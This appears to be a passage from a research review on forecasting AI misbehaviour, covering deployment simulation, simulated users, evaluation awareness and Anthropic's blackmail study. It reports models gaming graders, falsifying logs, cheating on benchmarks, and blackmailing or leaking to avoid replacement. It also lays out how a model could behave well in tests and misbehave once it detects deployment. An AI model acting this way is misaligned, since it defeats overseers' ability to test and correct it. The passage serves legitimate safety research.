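The audit for new misbehaviour did better with the same behaviour, calculator hacking. It would have found this before GPT-5.1's release, according to a retrospective test on a simulation of the model. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, with a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers calculated that they would probably have noticed any new kind that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, assuming the audit catches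 anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

### Simulating the tools of coding agents

An inaccurate environment matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session. Williams and colleagues tested whether they could simulate those calls well enough, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used GPT-5.4 in the coding product Codex. They simulated GPT-5.5's behavior on the same work, with GPT-5.4 as the simulator model.

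They gave the simulator model four resources:

- **The original session.** If the new agent repeats a command, the simulator model can return the original result. It can also reproduce problems such as a service being briefly unavailable, which are worth keeping because unexpected tool failures often lead agents to misbehave.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** Commands that need nothing from outside can run on a copy of the real files, so their results are real.
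- **A database of past tool calls.** The simulator model can look up what a particular tool's results usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** It can check what a request would probably have returned, without changing anything.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated endings of a session in random order and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all four, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. By the earlier formula for win rates, the share of simulated endings it recognised fell from about 77% to 1%.

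The judge had the same weaknesses as the simulator model, since both were GPT-5.4, but the researchers tried to make the judge's test demanding by alternately improving the simulator's instructions and the judge's over eight rounds. GPT-5.4's behaviour is more convincing evidence. It misbehaved at roughly the same rates in the simulation as in its real sessions. In the same simulation, GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the researchers do not report whether it also did so in real work. This part of the method has therefore not been fully tested by making a forecast before a release and checking it afterwards.

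The records are also least useful when the new agent does something its predecessor never did, which is when evaluators need them most. The original session can't show what would have happened next. For example, if the office agent emails a customer to ask for a password, read-only access may give the simulator model the customer's earlier messages, but the model still has to invent the reply.

### Recognising the simulation

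A forecast could fail if the model recognises the simulation and behaves better than usual. To check for this, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts as tests.

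The model's visible reasoning showed the same pattern. Statements that its alignment was being evaluated appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming. A broader category, any reasoning about how the model's work was overseen, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones, and between 62% and 76% of runs in the alignment tests.

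The traditional tests were mostly easy to spot from their format, such as an exam question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". Some real conversations also looked like tests, because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The close match between real and simulated conversations is less surprising than the contrast with traditional tests, because everything before the last reply in a simulated conversation is real. The match is good evidence that these forecasts were not distorted by models recognizing the tests. It doesn't show that evaluators could hide a test of a rare and dangerous situation equally well, because they would have to write most of that situation themselves.

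### Repeating the forecasts with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who let researchers publish their chats in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates in real use.

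The results were weaker but still informative. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

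The old conversations even revealed a new fault. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in the WildChat simulation as in real use, although models several generations older had originally answered those users. Evaluators can therefore sometimes find a fault without a conversation in which it has already occurred.

WildChat was much less useful for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. Errors in those six were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across all the dishonesty categories, most of which are in the agent group, was only 3.6-fold. Still, the weakness is unsurprising, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages and 3% consisted only of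 a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the grader worked without it, the average error for those categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. That category depends on the difference between the model's answer to the user and the conclusions in its private reasoning.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies and compared the result with a ranking from Petri, the tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Everyday conversations may reveal a general tendency that also affects serious misconduct, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as complying too readily or making things up. The researchers don't know which explanation is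 right, but if it is the second, a good overall Petri score provides little reassurance about severe acts.

### Comparing simulated users with people

Deployment simulation doesn't need a simulated user, because it starts with a real person's message and stops after one reply. The researchers found no clear benefit from simulating more turns. But most tests of agents involve longer exchanges, so a person or a program has to play the user.

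Seshadri and colleagues tested how well models simulate users by having people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria take the simulated user's place. They used shopping tasks from τ-Bench, such as returning an item or changing an order, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. After running every task five times with a simulated shopper, they chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent never solved to tasks it solved every time. Each participant tried four of these tasks through a chat window. Most groups had about 40 people.

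With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, averaged over the six levels. With simulated shoppers, the average was 50% because of how the researchers had chosen the tasks. The overall figures were therefore close, but they hid larger errors at particular levels. To measure these, Seshadri and colleagues took the gap between the human and simulated success rates at each level, ignored its sign, and averaged the gaps:

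average gap = Σ wᵢ × |humanᵢ − simulatedᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of human attempts made at level i. The average gap for Americans was 15.1 percentage points. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated shoppers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks it solved 60% of the time with simulated shoppers, its success rate with people was only 39.0%. These errors ran in opposite directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall average.

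Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from the method. If the agent normally solves a task 30% of the time, it has about a one in six chance of failing five times in a row, and the task would then count as one it never solves. A second set of simulated runs would probably have produced some successes too. The method can't explain the gap on the moderately difficult tasks. The agent averaged 67.8% over all 115 shopping tasks with simulated users, so repeating tasks that had scored 60% should raise the score slightly, not lower it by 21 points.

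The table compares participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country. The researchers divided the American participants into speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
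| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but they did between the two American dialects. Across all ages, the rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of the other dialect. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. An evaluator who relied on the simulated average of 50% would have estimated the success rate correctly for speakers of Standard American English and overestimated it for everyone else.

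Simulated users also changed the kind of failure that appeared. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated shoppers and 45 with people. The agent alone was to blame in 22 of the simulated failures and 11 of the human ones. The user alone was to blame in 18 of the simulated failures and 28 of the human ones, because people misunderstood things, gave ambiguous answers or did only part of what the agent asked. This matters for safety because a common worry is that agents will act on a vague or mistaken request. If a simulated manager always names the right folder, the test can't show what the office agent does when a real manager names the wrong one.

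Better instructions can help. Simulated shoppers used polite expressions such as "please" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. Telling the simulated shoppers to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the groups they had represented worst. Faulty tasks, which τ-Bench is known to contain, are another possible problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared people and models on the same 165 τ-Bench tasks, with the same agent and scoring, so that the faults would affect both groups.

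The people in the study by Seshadri and colleagues followed written instructions about invented orders and had no money of their own at stake, so real customers may differ from simulated ones in further ways. The study also covers only one agent from 2024, on shopping tasks in English. It shows that testing with a plausible simulated user can give the wrong success rate, but researchers can't use its figures to correct tests of other agents.

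### How far such checks reach

These checks cover common misbehaviour in familiar kinds of use. OpenAI estimates that its experiments could not measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, the rarest failures would need far larger samples. The main forecasts also left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which users choose when they don't want a conversation saved. None of the 20 categories involves an agent copying itself, blackmailing somebody or breaking into a computer.

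Older conversations are also a poor guide to a model that works in a new way. In July 2026, a month after publishing its method, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model built for long-running tasks had failed in new ways that its pre-release tests had not captured. A limited number of employees had been using the model. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests before restoring limited use. Even a large archive of short sessions could hardly have shown how an agent behaves after many hours of work. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, accepts that some failures will appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

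A simulation that forecasts common misbehaviour well deserves some trust on rarer acts, because a faulty environment would probably distort both forecasts. But the errors in OpenAI's study varied greatly between categories, and accuracy on violent wrongdoing did not predict accuracy on calculator hacking. An error as large as the one on calculator hacking would matter far more for a severe act. If the forecast were one case in 10 million sessions, the real rate could be one in about 480,000. An agent with 10 million sessions a week would then produce about 21 cases a week instead of one.

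To validate a simulation of severe acts in the same way, evaluators would need many real severe acts for comparison, and they use simulation because they don't have them. They could instead take the few known incidents and check whether a simulation built without knowledge of each one would have produced the same behaviour. UK AISI's reconstruction of the July attack does not meet that condition, because the researchers started from the transcript. Even a simulation that reproduced three incidents out of three might miss more than 60% of such cases. Evaluators also can't use incidents to measure how often a simulation raises false alarms. They would need records of real situations in which an agent could have done serious harm but did not, and nobody reports those.

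## What if the model can tell that it is being tested?

A simulation that predicts common misbehaviour well can still mispredict a dangerous act if the model notices that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in real use, which is what evaluators usually worry about, or it may behave worse. Recent experiments suggest that whether it behaves better or worse depends on what it thinks the test is for.

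### Two biases in opposite directions

Evaluation awareness can make a test understate a model's danger, while simulation awareness can make the test overstate it. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model that recognises a test can spoil the results, whether it is misaligned or well-meaning. A misaligned model may pretend to be aligned until its release. A well-meaning model may be unable to take an unreal scenario seriously, so the evaluators are in effect asking it to play a role, and it may not act that way in a real situation. GPT-6 Astra, which usually recognised that AISI's tool results were fabricated, may have been playing such a role when it attacked.

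Both biases can affect the same test. Suppose that an agent would misbehave in 10% of real cases. In 40% of test runs it expects a grade and never misbehaves. In another 20% it thinks that the victims are fake and misbehaves 30% of the time. In the rest it takes the setting to be real. The measured rate is

(0.4 × 0%) + (0.2 × 30%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 10%

This is exactly right, but only because the errors cancel. If the evaluators then made the victims convincing without hiding the signs of grading, the test would be more realistic, but the measured rate would fall to 6% and become less accurate.

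Evaluators can try to separate the two effects by changing one of the agent's beliefs at a time. They could tell the agent in some runs that a reviewer will see everything it does, and in others that the accounts it can access are fake.

An agent may also expect someone to review its work in real use. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) define metagaming as a model's reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the story of its task. They point out that if a model behaves well only because it expects monitoring, it may misbehave where it thinks there is none, for example when a customer has asked the company not to store data. A test that accurately predicts the model's behavior in a closely monitored office could therefore be wrong about its behavior in an unmonitored one.

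### The safe-to-dangerous shift

Evaluators can remove individual clues, such as a file whose size changes between two commands. But the safe-to-dangerous shift remains, and it supports a general argument against relying on good behaviour in tests:

1. A safe test limits the harm that an agent can do.
2. A useful deployment leaves the agent with some power to do harm.
3. Some harmful actions would therefore succeed in deployment but not in the test.
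4. A sufficiently capable model could detect this difference, at least in some situations.
5. A model that wanted to do harm could behave well until it detected the difference.
6. Good behaviour in tests therefore cannot show that such a model would behave well in deployment.

The premises about safety and usefulness are hard to dispute. An office agent has to be able to send emails and change files to be of much use, and those same abilities let it leak a document or delete the only copy.

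It is less certain whether a model could detect the difference, but it could look for many signs of real use. Besides genuine payments and correspondence, an agent with internet access might find months of news about its own release and complaints from its users. Evaluators can forge any of these signs, but the forgeries have to be consistent with everything else the agent can check.

The agent also doesn't need to recognise every test. Recognising deployment can matter more, because the agent could treat every situation as a possible test and misbehave only when it finds something no evaluator could have staged. Suppose it finds such proof in one real session in 10,000. It would behave perfectly in any number of tests, and if evaluators asked it to sort tests from real sessions, it would do hardly better than chance. But with 10 million real sessions a week, it would have 1,000 weekly opportunities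 to do harm knowing that it wasn't being tested.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that if the record of a session contains any information about whether it is a test or a deployment, a capable agent can in principle act differently in the two. No finite number of tests can then distinguish an agent that is safe everywhere from one that is safe only under observation. Weak clues can be enough when an agent combines them. If ten independent details are each twice as likely in deployment as in a test, an agent that sees all ten can multiply its estimated odds of being in deployment by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

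The same approach limits how far an agent's behaviour can diverge. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper bound from the information about the setting that reaches the part of the model where it makes its decision. A simpler bound uses *a*, the best accuracy with which the model could tell the two settings apart if they were equally likely. For a single decision, the chance of misconduct in deployment can exceed the chance in a test by at most

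2a − 1

If the model can only guess, *a* is 0.5 and the two rates must be equal. At 60% accuracy, they could differ by up to 20 percentage points. To guarantee that they differ by no more than 0.1 percentage points, evaluators would have to show that the model could not exceed 50.05% accuracy. Measuring accuracy that precisely would take nearly 4 million trials, and the result would hold only if the model had tried its best.

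### Why it is hard to measure recognition

Evaluators can ask a model whether it is being tested, read its reasoning for signs of suspicion, or train a probe, a small program that looks for those signs in the model's internal activity. To check any of these methods, they need cases in which the model really is deployed and has the power to do harm. They have no such cases before release, when the method is supposed to help them decide whether to deploy the model with that power.

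Replaying recorded conversations helps a little. Williams and colleagues found that signs that a model recognized a test were about as rare in replayed conversations as in real ones. But the recordings come from work that OpenAI had already trusted an earlier model to do, so they can't show whether a new model would notice that it had been given more power.

The direct methods also depend on the model being honest or open. A model that intends to hide its behaviour has no reason to answer truthfully when asked whether it is in a test. It may also suspect a test and act on that suspicion without saying so, as *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns.

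When a model doesn't mention being tested, the reason can be unclear, as a case reported by Schoen and Nitishinskaya shows. In one of their tests, OpenAI's o3 recorded values above a permitted limit and could falsify the log to avoid a penalty. An early version, trained only for capability, mentioned grading or oversight in 54.9% of runs and misbehaved in 95.2%. In the released version, those figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Training may have taught the model to act well for good reasons, or just to stop writing about the grader. The researchers are still working on a way to tell these apart.

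More generally, a dependable measure of realism is unlikely to be easy to find, because it would let developers make models much safer. They could keep improving a test until no model could distinguish it from deployment, then use that test in training to remove any misconduct they could identify, except very rare acts.

### Replies to the argument

Most people who reply to this concern accept that the difference exists but deny that today's models can exploit it reliably. Models do make crude mistakes about what is real. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gives an example in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). His team wanted one of OpenAI's o4-mini models to believe something about its successor, but the model would accept only GPT-5 as the successor's name, so the team had to change the whole scenario to suit this false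 belief.

This reply is a good reason not to assume that present models are carrying out an elaborate plan. It is less reassuring about simpler behaviour, because training could give a model a habit of behaving well in settings that look like tests, without any reasoning about deployment. Researchers also have to check again whether the reply holds for each new model.

Another suggestion is to test how well people can tell a test from real deployment. A company can safely give trusted people real power in the real setting, which it can't do with an untested model. It could give skilled testers the same information and tools as the agent and ask them to find a way to identify deployment. If they all fail, a model of roughly human ability would probably fail too.

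That conclusion is only probable, for several reasons. If 20 testers all fail, as many as 14% of equally skilled people might still succeed, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. A model in wide use would also get far more than 20 attempts. It may notice statistical patterns in text that people miss, and it may have read published descriptions of the test. Human testing could therefore support a claim about a specific model and set of clues, but that claim would weaken as models improved.

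Evaluators could also build two safe settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like a deployment, and see whether the model behaves differently between them. A difference would be useful evidence of a problem, but finding none would prove much less, because a clever model could recognise that both settings were tests.

Defenders of this method can make the staged distinction easier to spot than the real one between testing and deployment. A model that misses the easier distinction should also miss the harder one. But evaluators must know how hard the real distinction is to spot, and one clue they overlooked could make it easy. For example, a model might treat a date more than a year in the future as a sign of deployment, and behave well in every test because evaluators never tried such a date.

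Another approach is to make the model less able to use the clues. Santos-Grueiro trained open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can inspect, so that simple probes could no longer easily detect whether the setting was a test. This reduced misbehaviour in three constructed cases, including one in which a model wrote insecure code after a certain date. But misbehaviour sometimes fell even though the probe could still detect the cue, and stronger training sometimes made the misbehaviour return. Santos-Grueiro concludes that the method makes it harder for a model to behave differently when tested but can't guarantee that it won't.

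The argument also applies only to models that would deliberately hold back. An agent that deletes the wrong folder through carelessness has no reason to check whether it is being watched, so tests can still provide evidence about such mistakes. For deliberate misconduct, it matters whether real models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

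Anthropic tried to find out in 2025 by interfering with the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can break this activity into features, which are patterns that appear in response to a particular kind of content. According to Hobbhahn, Anthropic chose features that had become much stronger during the training meant to make the model behave well. Many related to fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-written text, or AI safety. The researchers then weakened some of these features during the model's tests.

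According to the online reference Longterm Wiki, the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original 0% rate was therefore partly due to the model recognising the test, or to something closely tied to that recognition.

Even at the highest rate, the model behaved well in 91% of cases. Recognition was not the only reason for its good behaviour, although some recognition may have survived the suppression. It is also unclear exactly what the researchers suppressed. A feature that responds to suspicious content might help a model spot a scam email, so weakening it could make the model more gullible as well as less aware of the test. Hobbhahn thinks the result fits the idea that models act on their recognition, but that questions about causation remain.

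He also describes an experiment by Apollo and OpenAI that changed the model's written reasoning instead of its internal activity. When the researchers removed the model's remarks about a test from its reasoning and let it continue, it misbehaved covertly more often. When they inserted similar remarks into reasoning that had contained none, covert misbehaviour fell. Both effects were partial but statistically significant.

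The two experiments intervened in different ways and found effects in the same direction, which is fairly strong evidence that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour. But the tests were for misconduct such as deception, where a model that recognises the test can easily guess what the evaluators want to see.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), found the opposite bias. It examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and must decide how to respond. It compared each model's success rate in safety tests with its success rate on comparable decisions in production. All six models did worse in the tests.

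The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. In a hypothetical example, the office agent finds a locked folder, and the evaluators want to know whether it will ask for permission. If the agent guesses that they are measuring persistence, it may look for a way around the lock and so fail the test. An agent doing ordinary work has less reason to guess at a hidden purpose, so it may ask.

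Hsu and Arnesen added statements to the tests to see whether such beliefs could change a model's behaviour. Telling the agent only that someone was evaluating it made no significant difference. Its success rate shifted substantially when the statement named the correct objective, and substantially in the opposite direction when it named a wrong one.

In OpenAI's comparison, the tests made the models look less safe than they were in production. Evaluators therefore can't treat a measured rate of misconduct as a minimum for the real rate, which would be valid only if models always behaved better in tests. A fixed correction wouldn't work either, because the gap differed between models. A developer might even close the gap by training a model to guess the objectives of tests more accurately, without changing how it treats real users.

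Other experiments support the idea that a model's beliefs about grading can strongly affect its behavior. *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI. The researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish its work.

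A late training version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If it had been trying to follow the leaders' wishes, the pattern should have been reversed. This version was unfinished, so the figures may not apply to the one OpenAI released.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. When its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. Its reasoning identified a test in both cases, so a single rate of test recognition would have hidden the difference.

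### How strong is OpenAI's explanation?

The gap may have a simpler explanation. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out that a model can believe a test is real and still behave differently in deployment, because the work there is different. For example, a test in which an agent designs a company's security from scratch may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves when it joins an existing security team. Similarly, OpenAI's tests may have contained harder or stranger obstacles than those in production, even though Hsu and Arnesen chose comparable decisions.

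A confusing test could also lead a model to misjudge the test's purpose and to act wrongly, without the first causing the second. The added statements help answer this objection because they changed the model's behaviour within the same tests. But stating an objective also works as an instruction. Telling an agent that a test checks whether it respects locked files comes close to telling it to respect them. The experiment therefore shows that a stated objective can change behaviour a lot, but it is weaker evidence that the models' own guesses caused the whole gap.

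The finding on the plain statement also differs from some others. *WARP* studied web-browsing agents that encounter malicious instructions hidden on a page. In one of its four sets of tests, telling the agents they were being evaluated lowered the attackers' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. A statement of the same length on another subject did not have this effect, so the extra text alone can't explain the drop.

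*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports a larger effect in a small, tentative experiment. The task gave the model an obvious chance to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs. The same line cut cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

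Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's wider set of tests, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a weakness in its grading. It seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5. An evaluator who looked only at the tests with planted temptations might have concluded that the new model was much more honest than Opus 5.5.

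These results are compatible if a model responds mainly to what it predicts will count as success. In a test of deception or obvious cheating, that is usually easy to predict, so recognising the test makes the model look better. When the model meets an ambiguous warning in the middle of a long job, it may predict wrongly and look worse. The line peralice added also named behaviour as the thing being measured, which is a stronger hint than the word "evaluation". This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it across all these tasks and models.

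OpenAI's result doesn't answer the safe-to-dangerous argument either. The study measured how models respond to warnings and restrictions, mostly in situations where they had no evident reason to do harm. A model that intended harm and correctly guessed a test's objective would pass it.

### How often models recognise tests

Test recognition has become much more common since early 2025, although no single measure covers all developers. The figures in the table count different things, so only those based on the same kind of measurement can be compared.

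| Model | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1–2% | Test cases in which the model mentioned a test |
| o3, early in one stage of training | 2% | Alignment tests in which the model mentioned such a test |
| o3, later in the same stage | 20.6% | The same |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | Score in a study by Neo Research |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 80% | The same |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% | Audits in which recognition appeared to influence a choice |
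| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% | The same |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | The same |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | The same |

The Neo Research figures come from a June 2026 study by a laboratory in Singapore. It used an Anthropic test in which fictional events threaten a model's goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the figures for Chinese models had risen from near zero towards American levels within a few months. The laboratory tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, and linked the rise to their growing general ability. The 60% figure for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 comes from *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

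Anthropic's latest figures draw on the tested model's internal activity as well as its text. Another model, with tools for reading that activity, investigates each audit, and a judge scores the evidence that the tested model recognized the test from 1 to 10. The percentages count audits that scored 6 or more, meaning that the recognition seemed to affect something the model did. They may therefore include recognition that the model never mentioned, but they exclude cases in which it noticed the test and behaved no differently.

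*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and could not properly assess their alignment because they were so aware of being tested.

Recognising a test can make a model look more capable as well as better behaved. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks models to find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the stored answers. Its correct answers in those cases were not evidence that it could do the research.

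Training seems to produce some of this recognition without anyone intending it. The rise in o3 from 2% to 20.6% happened during capability training, before any safety training. Over the same period, the model never mentioned alignment testing in ordinary capability tests, so it had not simply started calling everything an alignment test. It did reason more about graders and rewards in general, and sometimes searched its files for the program that would grade its work.

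Developers have found it hard to stop models from recognizing tests. In another experiment, Apollo and OpenAI removed examples that mentioned tests from the material used to train a model against deception, but the model still mentioned tests more often as training went on. Hobbhahn therefore expects recognition to appear by default in models trained this way, whichever company builds them. He also worries that attempts to reduce it may only make it less visible. He asks how far evaluators can trust the other 80% of transcripts if 20% mention a test.

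The trend is weaker in some models and settings. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no explicit recognition of being tested in most of the open-weight models it tested on scenarios of agent misconduct. Recognition depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was, and removing instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this recognition. The wording of evaluators' instructions may therefore cause some of the recognition they measure.

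Reasoning about graders is also rare in ordinary work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in deployment. This is mildly reassuring evidence that models are not following the strategy of waiting for proof of real use, but it applies only to models that state such thoughts.

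Knowing how often a model recognises a test isn't enough to correct the test's result. The commentary *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic published the 43% recognition rate for Mythos 5.2 with little or no estimate of how recognition had changed the model's behaviour. In the worst case described earlier, the model's true rate of misconduct would be about 1.75 times the measured rate. If it misbehaved only because it thought the victims were fake, its true rate could be zero.

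Developers could start by reporting misconduct separately for runs with and without signs that the model recognized the test. That comparison would be rough, because an extreme scenario may make the model more likely both to suspect a test and to misbehave. Changing what the model believes within the same scenario gives better evidence, especially if evaluators vary the objective they state, not just whether they mention a test. OpenAI has also begun to track the gap between its tests and production directly. This can reveal bias in either direction for common decisions, but not for harmful acts too rare to appear in production records.

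## What may be concluded from a simulated result?

Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse, so evaluators can't infer its real behaviour directly from its test score. How much this matters depends on what they want to claim. If an agent blackmails a manager in a simulated office, they might report that such behaviour is possible, that this model does it more often than another, or that it will happen at a certain rate in real offices. If the agent behaves well, they might report that blackmail will not happen. The table lists these claims in order of how much evidence they need.

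| Claim | Extra assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is possible | The agent really did what the report describes, without an order to do it | A transcript that shows an instruction, a misunderstanding or help from the testers |
| One model does it more than another | The flaws of the test affect both models about equally | A reasonable change to the test that reverses the order |
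| It will occur at a given rate | The test situations match real ones in kind and frequency, and the model acts the same way in both | Records of real use that show a different rate |
| It will not occur | The tests covered every situation that could bring it out, and the model held nothing back | A single counterexample |

### The blackmail study

The best-known result of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025). The researchers gave 16 models from several companies the role of Alex, an agent that read all the email of a fictional firm and could send messages without approval. Their instructions gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the firm was moving towards a global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace Alex with a system that shared it. They also showed that Johnson was having an affair.

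In an initial demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 operated a computer desktop and read the emails from screenshots. Seven minutes before it was due to be replaced, it sent Johnson a message that hinted at the affair. This method was too slow for hundreds of runs, so in the main experiments the researchers supplied the emails as text and asked each model to think about what to do next.

The researchers deliberately closed off the alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him.

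To find out what caused the blackmail, the researchers also ran versions without the conflicting goal, the threat of replacement, or both. In a separate scenario, someone claiming to represent a rival company that shared Alex's goal asked for confidential defence blueprints. The emails in that scenario included a guarantee that nobody would replace Alex, so self-preservation could not explain a leak. The table gives results for eight of the models, each from 100 runs.

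| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail, with replacement only | Leak, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

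When the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone. When they kept both but told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%.

### Showing that a behaviour is possible

One clear transcript can show that a behaviour is possible, but only if the agent did what the report describes. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at AISI recall a famous story about GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and posed as a blind person to get the worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit to the model and did the browsing for it. In another study, researchers counted some unexpected chess moves as attempts to cheat, although the model may have just played badly.

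Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Trainers reported remarkable results, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" when it saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the blackmail scenario also prompted its result, because it put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways for the model to meet its goal. They suspect that alarming cover stories make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model instructed to recommend one dessert may waver if it learns that another is better, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. When the conflicting instructions are to finish a task and to shut down, researchers may describe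 the same wavering as resistance to shutdown.

Their criticism that such studies often lack control conditions applies less to this one. The versions without a threat or a conflicting goal show that learning a secret wasn't enough to make the model blackmail someone. Obedience to an assigned goal can't explain why Opus 4 blackmailed Johnson in 86% of runs in which it had no such goal. Obedience remains a plausible explanation for GPT-4.1, whose blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero when the researchers removed the goal. A further control could have offered an honest way out, such as a chief executive who answered email, though the researchers say that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them.

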